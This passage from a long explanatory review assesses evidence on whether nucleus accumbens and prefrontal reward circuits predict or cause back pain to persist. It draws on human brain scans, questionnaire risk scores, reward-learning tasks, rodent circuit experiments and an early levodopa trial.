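In Chicago, patients whose pain persisted had initially rated it 68 out of 100, compared with 58 for those who recovered. If the ratings followed bell curves, the initial rating alone would have predicted persistence with an AUC of about 0.66. Mišić and colleagues adjusted the scan values for age, sex and head movement but not for initial pain, so it is unclear how much the scan would add to patients' own pain ratings.

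The study also gives little support to the idea that learning or reward explains who recovers. The right superior longitudinal fasciculus is involved in attention and in sensing the body's position, and Mišić and colleagues suggested that body awareness might protect people from chronic pain. They also expected a difference in the uncinate fasciculus, a tract between prefrontal and limbic regions that is involved in learning and memory, but found none. They suggested that anisotropy might be the wrong measure for that tract, or that the tract plays no part in this kind of learning. The location also differed from Mansour's earlier finding, which was on the left side of the brain.

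Mišić and colleagues also trained models on connections throughout the brain. Their best model had an AUC of 0.67 in New Haven patients held out of training, but only 0.53 in Mannheim.

### A reanalysis of the original project

For each patient, Wunderlich and colleagues compared the functional connectivity between every pair of brain regions with that of the 43 healthy people. They counted a connection as abnormal if it was more than three standard deviations from the healthy group's average. A region's score was the number of abnormal connections it had.

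They then trained computer models to use these scores to tell the 23 patients whose pain persisted from the 23 who recovered. They trained on a random 80 per cent of the patients, tested on the rest, about nine people, and repeated this 1,000 times. The models did best with a set of six regions in the frontal, temporal and somatosensory cortex, which did not include the accumbens and gave an average AUC of 0.87.

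This analysis was poorly suited to finding the 2012 result, which may explain why the result did not appear in patients from the same project. Wunderlich and colleagues divided the brain using the Automated Anatomical Labeling (AAL) atlas. The first version of the atlas has no separate accumbens region, whereas AAL3 does. The methods section refers only to the AAL atlas, without giving a version. If the researchers used the first version, the accumbens could not have appeared in the results.

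Even with a separate accumbens region, the analysis could easily have missed the effect. An AUC of 0.83 means the two group averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Recovering patients resembled healthy people in the 2012 study, so a typical patient with persisting pain would have fallen well short of the three-standard-deviation cut-off, and Wunderlich and colleagues would have counted that patient's connection as normal. They warn against concluding that the accumbens is unimportant.

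The findings in the six regions do not clearly support learning either. Three regions had more abnormal connections in patients whose pain persisted, and the other three had more in patients who recovered. Wunderlich and colleagues linked the first pattern to difficulty in controlling thoughts about pain, and the second to emotional resilience. If abnormal connections can be harmful in one region and helpful in another, almost any result will fit the theory. The researchers did not analyse any measure of learning, avoidance or catastrophic thinking, and described their interpretation as a source of hypotheses.

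There are also signs that the AUC of 0.87 is too high. It fell to 0.81 when the researchers tested on 30 per cent of the patients instead of 20, and to 0.76 when they added age and sex to the model. Yet age was informative. Patients whose pain persisted averaged 47 years and those who recovered averaged 41, and that difference alone implies an AUC of about 0.66. Adding useful information made the predictions worse, so the model probably had too few patients to learn from. The researchers also reported that six regions worked better than any other number. They chose the regions within each training group, but they needed the test patients' results to know that six was best.

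### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose a brain measure has a true AUC of 0.65, and many teams each test it on 20 patients whose pain persists and 20 who recover. By chance, 19 out of 20 teams would get AUCs between about 0.48 and 0.82. Only results above roughly 0.68 would be statistically significant. If journals published only those, the average published AUC would be about 0.74. With 200 patients in each group, nearly every team would get a significant result, and the published average would stay close to 0.65.

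Searching through many measures, as a whole-brain analysis does, makes the problem worse. Suppose a team tests 100 brain measures that are unrelated to each other or to pain. With 20 patients in each group, the best measure would have an AUC of about 0.73 on average, compared with only about 0.57 with 200 in each group. Researchers can also choose how to clean the signal, divide up the brain and define recovery, which creates more opportunities for chance findings.

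Wunderlich and colleagues randomly reassigned the outcomes among the 46 patients and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. The scans could predict these shuffled outcomes only by chance, and the AUC lay between 0.28 and 0.72 in 95 per cent of the runs. The real AUC of 0.87 was well outside that range, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But such a wide range also means that the true figure could be a good deal lower than 0.87.

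A model's measured accuracy can vary widely with the test researchers use, even in the same patients. Wunderlich and colleagues combined their six regions into a single score, which averaged 1.25 in patients whose pain persisted and 0.44 in those who recovered. Given the spread of the scores, this implies an AUC of about 0.96, but in the same patients the researchers had used to build the score. The AUC fell to 0.87 when the researchers tested on patients left out of the training, and to 0.81 when they left out more. Nobody knows yet how far it would fall at another hospital. Repeating the split 1,000 times can't show this, because every split draws on the same 46 people.

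Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions*, say small samples are one reason many reported brain markers of pain may not generalise. They also cite research in which models accurately predicted clinical outcomes in the trials used to build them, but often did no better than chance in other patients.

### Questionnaires and much larger samples

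A scan is worth its cost only if it adds something to cheaper predictors. *A prognostic risk score for development and spread of chronic pain* (Tanguay-Sabourin, Fillingim and colleagues, 2023) reports a risk score built from 99 items on subjects such as mood, sleep, physical health and work, none of which asked about pain. The researchers used data from UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British adults aged 40 to 69 when invited to join. They trained their model on 445,132 people and tested it on 48,079 others who returned about nine years later. The score predicted who would develop widespread or disabling pain, or pain in more parts of the body, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.78.

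They then reduced the score to six yes-or-no items: sleeplessness, tiredness, feeling fed up, having seen a doctor about anxiety or depression, stressful life events, and a body mass index above 30. In UK Biobank, it predicted various kinds of chronic pain nine years later with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.73. In 4,710 people from a Finnish cohort, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.66. These figures are no more impressive than those for white matter, but they come from much larger groups, and a nurse could ask the questions over the phone.

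The questionnaire and the 2012 scan were tested on different tasks, so their AUCs do not show which is better. Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues studied the general population, including many people without pain, while Baliki and colleagues tried to tell apart patients who already had back pain. UK Biobank volunteers are also mostly white and tend to be healthier than average. To compare the two approaches, researchers would have to use both on the same patients.

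Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues tested one brain measure, the tonic pain signature, in the same people. Its correlation with the number of painful body sites was 0.038, so it accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation between people, compared with 14 per cent for the 99 questionnaire and physical items.

Fillingim and colleagues used UK Biobank to test whether many more biological measures, including brain structure and functional connectivity, could distinguish people who reported chronic pain from people without pain. Models based on the brain, bones, blood or genes had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.59, while models based on psychological and social measures had AUCs above 0.70 for pain in every part of the body. Brain scans were better at detecting certain diseases than at detecting pain, with an AUC of 0.87 for multiple sclerosis and 0.70 for fibromyalgia.

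The questionnaires had an advantage in this comparison. Chronic pain disturbs sleep and mood, so some of the answers that helped to identify people in pain may have been consequences of the pain. The brain scans could have had the same advantage, because UK Biobank took them at a visit where participants also reported their current pain. If years of pain change the brain, recognising existing pain from a scan should be easier than predicting future pain, so an AUC below 0.60 is discouraging.

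Even so, this result does not rule out the 2012 finding. Fillingim and colleagues grouped people whose pain had many causes, and most had probably been in pain for much longer than three months. An effect specific to the accumbens in early back pain could be missed in such a mixed group. Detecting it would take a large group of patients with subacute back pain and a connectivity measure chosen before the study began. In December 2024, Mišić and colleagues wrote that brain predictors still lacked large multisite validation. In August 2026, Wunderlich and colleagues wrote that no clinically validated functional scan was available to predict who would develop chronic back pain.

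## Do people whose pain persists learn differently from reward and relief?

To measure learning, researchers have to control what people expect and what they then receive, and record how they respond when the two differ. Functional connectivity does not measure learning, and many experiments on reward in people with chronic pain measure something else, such as how much people want or enjoy a reward.

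Wanting, enjoying and learning about a reward usually go together, but one can change without the others. A woman with back pain may still know which café has the best cake and enjoy a slice when a friend brings it round, but no longer want it enough to walk there. That could explain why she stays at home, but not why her back still hurts. A difference in learning can explain why pain lasts only if it is there before the pain becomes chronic.

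### Why the end of pain can act as a reward

When pain stops suddenly, people often feel better than normal. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* explains this with opponent-process theory, which holds that anything that pushes the body away from its normal state triggers an opposing process, so that if the original push ends abruptly, the person briefly feels the opposite of what they felt before. In one test of the idea, healthy volunteers rated their relief when painful heat stopped. The relief was weaker than the pain had been, but it was stronger after more intense pain.

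The prediction-error rule leads to a similar result for a different reason. Pain that stops unexpectedly produces a positive error, just as an unexpected reward does. Whatever the person did just before the relief gains value, so they are more likely to do it again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, "negative" because something unpleasant goes away. Punishment has the opposite effect, making people less likely to repeat what they did.

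Rats cannot rate their relief, so *Pain relief produces negative reinforcement through activation of mesolimbic reward-valuation circuitry* (Navratilova, Xie and colleagues, 2012) tested whether rats preferred a place where they had felt it. The researchers cut into the skin and muscle of one hind paw. A day later, they injected salt water behind the knee and put the rat in one chamber. Four hours after that, they injected lidocaine in the same spot to block signals from the wound and put the rat in a different chamber. When the rats could choose, they spent more time in the lidocaine chamber. Rats without a wound showed no such preference, and neither did wounded rats that received lidocaine in the other leg, so the drug was not pleasant in itself.

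Four days after the cut, the nerve block no longer produced a preference, although the paw was still unusually sensitive to heat. A resting rat would get little relief from the block if its paw hurt only when something touched it. The experiment therefore seems to detect continuing background pain, which most tests on rats miss.

Navratilova and colleagues also found that dopamine in the accumbens rose by up to 63 per cent after the nerve block in wounded rats, compared with about 500 per cent after cocaine. When they blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens ten minutes before the nerve block, the preference disappeared. The blocker alone did not make rats like or dislike a chamber. This is much stronger evidence that dopamine plays a causal role than a correlation in a brain scan would be. However, the blocker could have stopped the rats from learning where relief came or made the relief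 feel less good. The wound was also only a day old, so the experiment shows how relief normally reinforces behaviour, not what happens in chronic pain.

In 2010, Baliki, Geha and colleagues scanned patients with chronic back pain and healthy volunteers as painful heat started and stopped. In the healthy volunteers, the accumbens signal rose briefly both times, and the response when the heat stopped predicted how much relief they felt. In the patients, the signal fell when the heat stopped. Accumbens activity distinguished the two groups very accurately, even though both groups rated the heat similarly.

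Relief may still have worked as a reward for the patients, and their signal may have reversed because they were in a different situation, not because they learned differently. Strong pain in one part of the body often dulls pain elsewhere. If the heat had been easing the patients' back pain, that pain would have worsened when the heat ended, and a healthy learning system would respond with a negative prediction error. The rise at the start of the heat also shows that the accumbens was not simply signalling reward. The researchers linked these brief rises to salience, meaning how much an event stands out, whether it is good or bad.

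### A reward task in people with recent back pain

The chronic patients in that experiment had already been in pain for a long time. In *Corticostriatal circuits in the transition to chronic back pain*, Löffler, Levine and colleagues (2022) scanned 50 people with more recent (subacute) back pain during a reward task and followed them for six months. They also tested 29 people with chronic back pain and 29 without pain.

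Zhang and Hu (2022) describe the task in *Reward learning in the development and maintenance of chronic back pain*, a commentary in the same journal issue. Participants saw coloured arrows and had to respond as quickly as possible to win money or pain relief, which they received half the time. If the reward is worth 1, a participant who knows the odds expects 0.5, so winning produces a prediction error of +0.5 and missing out produces one of −0.5.

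The left accumbens responded more strongly to money outcomes in patients whose pain later persisted. The response correlated with the percentage change in patients' pain over six months and distinguished those who recovered from those who did not. With 50 patients, the strength of such a correlation is uncertain. For example, a correlation of 0.35 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.57.

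Löffler and colleagues concluded that prediction errors in the accumbens predict who will develop chronic pain, but the direction of the result makes this less certain. According to Zhang and Hu, patients whose pain persisted had a higher response both when they won money and when they did not. A prediction error should raise the signal after a win and lower it after a miss. If these patients simply had larger prediction errors, their response to misses should have been lower than other patients'. A higher response to both outcomes looks more like a strong reaction to anything important, as in the heat experiment.

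The odds also stayed at 50 per cent, so players had little left to learn once they were used to the game. The result is decent evidence that the accumbens of some patients reacts unusually strongly to outcomes early on, but weaker evidence that these patients learn at a different rate.

Brain responses to money also predicted pain better than responses to relief did, which is surprising if abnormal learning from relief is what makes pain last. For relief, the researchers could distinguish the outcome groups by the detailed pattern of activity in the right accumbens, but this was while the arrows were on the screen, before participants knew whether relief would come. Two kinds of reward, three events (cue, win and miss) and three brain regions make 18 combinations, so about one finding would be expected by chance without a correction for multiple tests.

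The study's resting scans may matter more for the 2012 finding than the task does. Stronger resting connectivity between the left accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, predicted that pain would persist. This supports Baliki and colleagues' original result in new patients who were not rating their pain. During the task, stronger connectivity between the right accumbens and the same part of the cortex when patients missed out on money also predicted persistence.

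In people who already had chronic pain, the differences were mostly in the prefrontal cortex. Their ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded less to winning money than that of pain-free people, and more to the arrows that signalled a chance to win. Resting connectivity did not differ significantly between the groups. None of the brain responses predicted how severe their pain was, which makes it harder to argue that these responses keep the pain going.

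Löffler and colleagues suggested that the brain explores new feedback while pain is becoming chronic, and later exploits what it has learned. The shift from outcome to cue resembles what happens when a learner comes to rely on a cue. But the subacute and chronic patients were different people, and the task rewarded fast responses, not decisions about whether to try something new. Zhang and Hu pointed out that the researchers did not scan the subacute patients again at six months. A second scan could have shown whether patients whose pain persisted were starting to resemble the chronic group.

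### Motivation after years of pain

Much of the other evidence comes from people who have lived with pain for years. Alldritt, Jammoul and colleagues (2025), in *Loss of effort in chronic low-back pain patients*, tested how hard 82 such patients, in pain for eight years on average, would work for money. On each round, participants chose between an easy and a hard task, both of which involved pressing a button rapidly. The easy task could win them $1.00, and the hard one between $1.24 and $4.30. The screen showed the stakes and the chance that the completed task would pay out, which was 12, 50 or 88 per cent. Participants therefore didn't have to learn the odds or the stakes, so the task measures wanting.

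Patients chose the hard task less often than 43 pain-free people did. The gap was widest at the higher odds, when effort was most likely to pay off. To find out why, Alldritt and colleagues fitted a model in which the subjective value of an option is

SV = R × P^h − k × E

Here R is the reward, P is the chance of winning it, and E is the effort, set at 0.3 for the easy task and 1.0 for the hard one. The parameter h sets how strongly the odds count, and k sets how much effort lowers a task's value to the person. Suppose the hard task offers $4 and the easy one $1, both at 88 per cent, and h is 1. For someone with a k of 2, the hard task is worth 4 × 0.88 − 2 × 1.0 = 1.52 and the easy one 1 × 0.88 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.28, so the hard task is the better choice. For someone with a k of 4, the values fall to −0.48 and −0.32, so the easy task is the better choice.

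If chronic pain makes people more averse to effort, patients should have a higher k. Their average was 3.30, against 2.57 in pain-free people, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). The other parameters did not differ significantly. Patients in more pain tended to have a higher k, but the correlation was only 0.24. The model therefore doesn't explain why the patients chose the hard task less often.

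Motivation looks different in gambling experiments. In *Risky monetary behavior in chronic back pain*, Berger, Baria and colleagues (2014) offered people bets that might win one amount or lose another. As the possible gain increased, patients' willingness to bet rose about 23 per cent more steeply than that of pain-free people. The groups did not differ significantly in their response to possible losses. They reported that this behaviour was unrelated to pain on the day, but their figures imply that the correlation included only about nine patients, too few to rule out a link.

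Brain activity during the bets did not differ between the groups. At rest, however, the accumbens was more closely connected with the hippocampus and amygdala in patients, and with frontal regions in pain-free people. Participants with weaker connections between the accumbens network and frontal regions tended to have a steeper response to gains. The patients' weaker frontal connectivity fits Park and colleagues' finding of weaker connectivity with the medial prefrontal cortex in people who had been in pain for many years. It also suggests that the strong connectivity Apkarian's laboratory found in early back pain does not simply keep increasing as pain persists.

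People can also want something because a cue reminds them of it, as when the smell of bread draws someone into a bakery. Nees, Ruttorf and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-behaviour correlates of habitual motivation in chronic back pain*, tested this in 30 patients and 30 healthy people. Participants pressed buttons linked to pictures of food they liked, then watched abstract pictures appear alongside the same foods. Finally, they saw the abstract pictures without the food and pressed the buttons again. People normally press a food's button more when they see the abstract picture that appeared with that food. This effect was weaker in patients.

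Nees and colleagues described this as reduced habitual behaviour. Strictly speaking, a habit is an action that continues after its reward has lost its appeal, which the experiment did not test. The researchers also excluded anyone who rated the abstract pictures below the middle of a nine-point scale after seeing them with food, because those people might not have learned the link between picture and food. The remaining patients had probably learned it, so their difficulty seems to have been acting on it.

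Patients in these studies may need a bigger reward before they act. In the effort game, they were most reluctant to choose the hard task when it paid little, and the gap between them and other people closed as the reward grew. In the gambling task, larger gains influenced patients' decisions more than other people's. In the food experiment, cues that patients rated as only mildly pleasant had the weakest effect, although part of that comparison seems to rest on eight people. A general loss of interest in reward would not produce this pattern. The pattern also doesn't require slower learning, because a person can learn exactly what a small reward is worth and still decide not to act on it.

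### Cause, consequence or something else?

Enjoyment may change too, but perhaps not until the pain has lasted for years. A group at Yale and Rochester found that people with chronic back pain liked fatty puddings less than healthy people did, but liked sugary drinks just as much. How much people liked the pudding predicted how much they ate if they were healthy, but not if they had chronic back pain. To see how this develops, the group then tested 51 people with subacute back pain and followed many of them for about a year (Lin, De Araujo and colleagues, 2022, *Chronic pain precedes disrupted eating behavior in low-back pain patients*). By then, 20 had recovered and 16 had not.

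Patients whose pain persisted still ate normally, while a separate group with more than five years of pain on average did not. Lin and colleagues concluded that disrupted eating follows chronic pain. But patients who recovered also showed disrupted eating, so years of pain cannot be the only cause. Depression might have contributed. When the study began, the patients who later recovered had higher depression scores than those whose pain persisted (6.9 versus 2.8). They also found their pain more distressing, the reverse of what Baliki and colleagues reported in 2012. The groups were small, so either pattern could be a coincidence.

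Löffler and colleagues' scans suggest that the accumbens can already respond differently when pain has lasted only weeks. The difference might have existed before the pain or developed during those weeks. Nees and colleagues also found evidence of a gradual change. Among 22 patients with chronic pain, the ventral striatum responded less to food cues in those who had been in pain longer (correlation −0.71). However, this relation depended on depression and anxiety, and the researchers tested each patient only once.

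According to *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain persistence* (2023), rewards and pleasant experiences can reduce pain in short experiments, partly through the brain's own opioids. People who respond less to rewards might therefore get less of this pain relief. But researchers know much less about how reward affects persistent pain.

Depression could explain at least part of the loss of motivation. Alldritt and colleagues stated that depressive symptoms did not account for their result, but their analysis only partly supports this. When they added depression scores, the overall difference between patients and pain-free people was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.61), although patients still held back more as the odds of winning improved. About a quarter of participants had no score on the depression questionnaire, so the smaller sample may explain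 some of the change. The adjustment is also hard to interpret, because if pain makes people depressed and depression reduces their motivation, adjusting for depression removes part of the effect of pain.

Opioid drugs are another possible explanation, because they act on the same circuits. *Dysregulation of Hedonic Processing in Chronic Pain* (2025), a review of animal studies, describes how chronic pain can reduce interest in natural rewards while making opioids more reinforcing, mainly because they relieve pain and distress. But opioids cannot easily explain the human results on effort and eating, because Alldritt and colleagues excluded patients on opioids and Lin and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken them in the past month. Removing patients on antidepressants or certain nerve-pain drugs did not change the effort result.

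The role of sleep is less settled. A question about sleeplessness was one of the six that helped Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues predict chronic pain, and Egorova-Brumley and colleagues linked poor sleep to a smaller accumbens. A tired person may also refuse extra work for a few dollars. Alldritt and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and study site, but not for sleep. Researchers would have to measure sleep and reward learning repeatedly from the first weeks of pain, and see which changes first, to separate their effects.

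### Learning from pain and learning from its absence

Someone could learn normally about money and still learn too much from pain, or too little from its absence. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain during human pain-avoidance learning* (Jepma, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on how 83 healthy people learned from both. In each of 144 rounds, participants chose between two options, either of which might bring almost two seconds of painful heat on the leg. The chance of pain changed gradually for each option, so participants had to keep learning, unlike the players in Löffler and colleagues' game.

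Jepma and colleagues found that a model with separate learning rates for pain and for its absence fitted better than a model with a single rate. In people who received a placebo, the learning rate was 0.72 after pain and 0.32 after they avoided it. The difference was in the same direction but less clear in 23 people from an earlier experiment, whose rates were 0.62 and 0.44.

This asymmetry can make an expectation of pain much slower to fade. Suppose someone thinks an option has a 50 per cent chance of hurting, and then it hurts. With a learning rate of 0.72, their estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.72 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.86. Each pain-free choice then lowers the estimate by 32 per cent, so it takes six in a row to bring it below 10 per cent. If the person learned from both outcomes at the same rate of 0.66, it would take two.

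The prediction-error signals also appeared in different parts of the brain. Unexpected pain produced them in deep brain regions and regions concerned with emotion, while the unexpected absence of pain produced them in the frontal and parietal cortex. Learning from avoided pain is therefore not simply the reverse of learning from pain, and it does not closely match reward learning in the accumbens either. Avoiding pain may also differ from relief, since the rats in Navratilova and colleagues' experiment were already in pain when relief came.

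Some participants received levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and others received naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. Both drugs raised the learning rate for avoided pain, to 0.66 with levodopa and 0.76 with naltrexone, which is about the level for received pain. The levodopa result fits the idea that dopamine helps people learn when something is safe. The naltrexone result is harder to explain, because Jepma and colleagues had expected blocking opioid receptors to slow any learning that depended on them.

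Neither drug helped participants avoid more pain. Their choices became more random, which may have cancelled out the benefit of faster learning about safety. The drugs also didn't change the brain's prediction-error signals, so it is unclear how they affected learning.

If some people learn unusually slowly from movements that do not hurt, they could go on expecting pain long after an injury has healed. Jepma and colleagues tested only healthy people, so we cannot tell from their results whether this happens in chronic pain. Researchers could test this by giving the same task to people with subacute back pain and checking whether a low learning rate for avoided pain predicts whose pain will last.

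## Does the reward circuit cause pain to persist?

A scan can show that a circuit behaves differently in people whose pain lasts. To find out whether the circuit causes the pain, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the pain changes. They can do this precisely in rats and mice, using a virus to make selected nerve cells respond to light or to a drug. In optogenetics, the virus gives the cells a light-sensitive protein, and light from a fibre in the brain switches them on or off. In chemogenetics, it gives them an artificial receptor, and a drug that acts on this receptor switches them on or off.

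Most of these experiments begin with nerve damage. In a common procedure, spared nerve injury, the surgeon cuts two of the three branches of the sciatic nerve in the thigh. Afterwards, the animal pulls its paw away from light touch or mild cold that would not normally hurt, a symptom called allodynia. Reflexes show how sensitive the paw is but not how much the pain bothers the animal, so researchers measure that with place tests like the one in which Navratilova and colleagues showed that relief can act as a reward.

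### Lost motivation and heightened sensitivity

The accumbens has a core and a surrounding shell. Most of its output cells carry either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors. Dopamine makes D1 cells easier to excite and D2 cells harder to excite. D2 cells form the indirect pathway.

In 2014, Neil Schwartz, Robert Malenka and colleagues at Stanford tested how hard mice in chronic pain would work for food. As Stanford Medicine's *Pain drain* describes, a mouse could at first earn a pellet with one nose poke, but the number required then rose. A week later, the mice were much less willing to work, even after the researchers relieved their pain. The cause was synaptic depression, a lasting weakening of the excitatory connections to D2 cells in the accumbens. This weakening depended on galanin, a small signalling protein. When the researchers stopped galanin from signalling through its receptor on these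 cells, the mice did not lose their motivation.

Stanford University's *Study reveals brain mechanism behind chronic pain's sapping of motivation* extends this result to people, but the experiment was on mice. The experiment shows that pain can change the accumbens in a way that can make an animal give up sooner, much as Alldritt's patients turned down the harder task. It does not show that this change keeps the pain going. If the change did sustain the pain, treating the pain without restoring the synapses should have been difficult.

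Two years later, Wenjie Ren, Apkarian and others at Northwestern found a change that did affect sensitivity to pain. *The Role of Mesostriatal Dopamine System and Corticostriatal Glutamatergic Transmission* (Ziółkowska, 2021) reviews their work. After a nerve injury, D2 cells in the inner (medial) part of the accumbens shell became more excitable, while D1 cells did not. Stimulating the D2 cells chemogenetically made injured mice even more sensitive to touch, and inhibiting them made the mice less sensitive. The accumbens therefore influenced a spinal reflex as well as registering how unpleasant the pain was.

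However, the researchers saw this effect five days after surgery. *Current Understanding of the Neural Circuitry in the Comorbidity of Chronic Pain*, a review of circuits shared by pain and anxiety, therefore suggests that the accumbens may help acute pain become chronic without causing it to persist.

In *Distinct nucleus accumbens neural pathways underlie separate behavioral features of chronic pain*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also manipulated D2 cells in the medial shell of the accumbens in mice with nerve injuries, and changed both pain sensitivity and behaviour that resembles depression. D2 cells with input from the thalamus contributed to the hypersensitivity, while those with input from the lateral septum contributed to the depression-like behaviour. Neighbouring cells of the same general type can therefore do different things, which is a problem for any theory that treats the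 accumbens as a single unit.

### A prefrontal pathway that relieves pain

The experiments most relevant to the human scans concern the connection from the prefrontal cortex to the accumbens. In *Activation of Corticostriatal Circuitry Relieves Chronic Neuropathic Pain*, Lee, Manders and colleagues (2015) used light to stimulate cells in the rat's prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex. In other tests, they stimulated the ends of these cells' fibres in the accumbens core.

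According to Ziółkowska, stimulation made healthy rats slower to react to painful stimuli and injured rats less hypersensitive. The rats came to prefer the place where they had received stimulation. Injured rats had also lost some of their preference for sugar water and gave up sooner in a swimming test, and stimulation reversed both changes.

Light can make nerve cells fire more strongly than they ever would naturally, so this experiment showed only that the pathway can relieve pain. *Inhibition of the Prefrontal Projection to the Nucleus Accumbens Enhances Pain Sensitivity* (Zhou, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it normally does so by silencing the same pathway. Healthy rats then pulled a paw away from heat sooner, and injured rats became more sensitive to cold.

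Zhou and colleagues also pricked healthy rats in a hind paw every ten seconds in each of two chambers, but used light to silence the pathway in only one. Later, when the rats could move freely between the chambers without pricks or light, they avoided the one where the pathway had been silenced. Control rats, which received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein, showed no preference. In another test, injured rats avoided a chamber where the researchers had silenced the pathway without pricking them, which suggests that silencing made their ongoing pain worse.

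Another explanation is that silencing the pathway is unpleasant in itself. Zhou and colleagues do not report testing whether healthy rats avoid it when they are not in pain. But unpleasantness would not explain the faster reactions to heat and cold. The tests of this pathway used only five to eight rats per group, and all the animals were male. One of the key comparisons was only just significant (p = 0.0495).

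The researchers also silenced the pathway in healthy rats and compared them with rats that had a nerve injury. Both groups avoided a chamber where they had received pinpricks, and their avoidance scores were nearly identical. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that a weakened pathway contributes to chronic pain, but the two groups may have behaved alike for different reasons. A stronger test would be to restore the pathway in injured rats to its normal level of activity, and no further, and see whether their behaviour returns to normal.

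### Why do people and rats seem to differ?

Baliki et al. and later Löffler et al. found that back pain was more likely to persist in people with stronger connectivity between the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex. In rats, stimulating a connection between roughly corresponding regions relieved pain. If the human scans measured activity in that same connection, the patients with the strongest connectivity should have been the least likely to have persistent pain.

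Part of the answer is that functional connectivity is only a correlation, which can rise even while the activity that two regions share falls. Suppose the signal in each of two regions is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and that both regions have the same amount of each. The correlation between them is

r = shared variance / (shared variance + private variance)

With a shared variance of 1 and a private variance of 3, the correlation r is 0.25. If both variances fall to 0.75, r doubles to 0.50 even though the regions share less activity. A patient could therefore have strong functional connectivity and a weak pain-relieving pathway. This removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why strong connectivity should go with lasting pain.

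Alternatively, the human scans may pick up a different connection from the one Lee and colleagues stimulated. Ziółkowska describes experiments by Gao and colleagues on the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies next to the prelimbic cortex in the rat. Both regions send fibres to the accumbens, but those from the anterior cingulate go to the medial shell. The cells that send these fibres became overexcitable after a nerve injury. Injured rats came to prefer the place where the researchers had silenced these cells, but uninjured rats did not. Silencing the cells left the rats' paws as sensitive as before, so this connection seems to make pain more distressing without making the paw more sensitive.

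The core and shell also differ in what their D2 cells do. Ren, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive alterations in the mesoaccumbal network after peripheral nerve injury*, studied the core. Together, the rodent experiments give this picture:

| Cells or connection | Effect of greater activity | Change after nerve injury | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex to core | Less hypersensitivity and distress | Prelimbic cortex less active | Lee and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
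| Anterior cingulate cortex to medial shell | More distress, no clear effect on sensitivity | Cingulate cells more excitable | Gao and colleagues |
| D2 cells in medial shell | More hypersensitivity | More excitable | Ren and colleagues (2016); Liu and colleagues |
| D2 cells in core | Less anxiety and social withdrawal, no effect on sensitivity | Stronger input from prelimbic cortex | Ren and colleagues (2021) |

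The core and shell of the nucleus accumbens are hard to tell apart in functional scans of people, and a sphere used to measure activity in the accumbens may cover parts of both. A high correlation between that activity and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex could therefore reflect a connection that relieves pain, one that makes it worse, or a mixture.

*Role of the Prefrontal Cortex in Pain Processing* instead suggests that the medial prefrontal cortex relieves pain through the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that can dampen pain signals in the spinal cord, and may make pain chronic through its connection with the accumbens. The results of Lee and Zhou do not fit this division, because the connection with the accumbens core also relieved pain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the accumbens may itself act through the periaqueductal grey.

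Strong connectivity may also be a response that compensates for pain. Ren and colleagues found in 2021 that a nerve injury strengthened the connections from the prelimbic cortex to D2 cells in the core. When they imitated this effect by activating those cells, injured mice became less anxious and more sociable, so the strengthening seems to help. If something similar happens in people, high connectivity might predict lasting pain because it is a response to a worse underlying problem. This could also explain why the two groups in the 2012 study reported similar pain at the start, since patients with a worse problem might have been suppressing more pain.

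A connection might also help at one stage of pain and do harm at another. Ziółkowska points out that most animal studies of "chronic" pain cover no more than two weeks, and many only a few days. The patients in the 2012 study had been in pain for about three months at their first scan. *Role of the Prefrontal Cortex in Pain Processing* cites scans of awake rats in which the prefrontal cortex and accumbens responded abnormally to harmless stimuli 28 days after a nerve injury. To show that a connection's effect changes over time, researchers would have to stimulate it at several stages and compare the results.

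The explanation based on different pathways has the best experimental support, because researchers have changed individual connections and seen opposite effects on pain. Compensation also has direct support, but it comes mainly from one study, and only the animals' anxiety and social behaviour improved. The effect of timing is plausible but largely untested. None of this evidence shows which explanation applies to the patients in the human scans. To find out, researchers would have to change the circuit in people.

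### Levodopa for recent back pain

Drugs offer one way to do so. The Northwestern group that studied D2 cells in the shell also gave injured rodents levodopa and an anti-inflammatory painkiller. According to Neuroscience News' *New Drug Therapy Could End Chronic Pain*, the combination eliminated the animals' chronic pain behaviour. The two drugs had to be given together and soon after the injury.

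The reasoning was that the shell's D2 cells had become overexcitable partly because they were getting too little dopamine. Other experiments support a role for dopamine, though not only through D2 cells. In *Relief of neuropathic pain by cell-specific manipulation of nucleus accumbens*, Sato, Narita and colleagues (2022) injected drugs that activate D1 or D2 receptors into the accumbens of animals with an injured sciatic nerve. Each drug partly reversed the animals' hypersensitivity to heat. However, Ziółkowska reviews earlier studies of short-lived pain in which drugs that act on D1 receptors made no difference.

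Some evidence also comes from people. Chronic pain is common in Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine-producing cells die. *Association between Chronic Pain and Alterations in the Mesolimbic Dopaminergic System* describes two studies, of 13 and 20 patients, in which levodopa brought unusually low pain thresholds back to normal. The review also describes 21 patients with severe cluster headaches who received electrical stimulation in the midbrain region that supplies the accumbens with dopamine. After about 18 months, their headaches were 60 per cent less frequent and 30 per cent less severe. The headache study had no comparison group, and neither Parkinson's disease nor cluster headache is a close model for back pain.

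In a small proof-of-concept trial, *Sex-Specific Pharmacotherapy for Back Pain* (2021), Reckziegel, Apkarian and colleagues tested the drug combination in people with recent back pain. Everyone took naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, with either levodopa or a placebo. Overall, adding levodopa did not clearly improve pain relief, but the researchers found signs that men and women responded differently.

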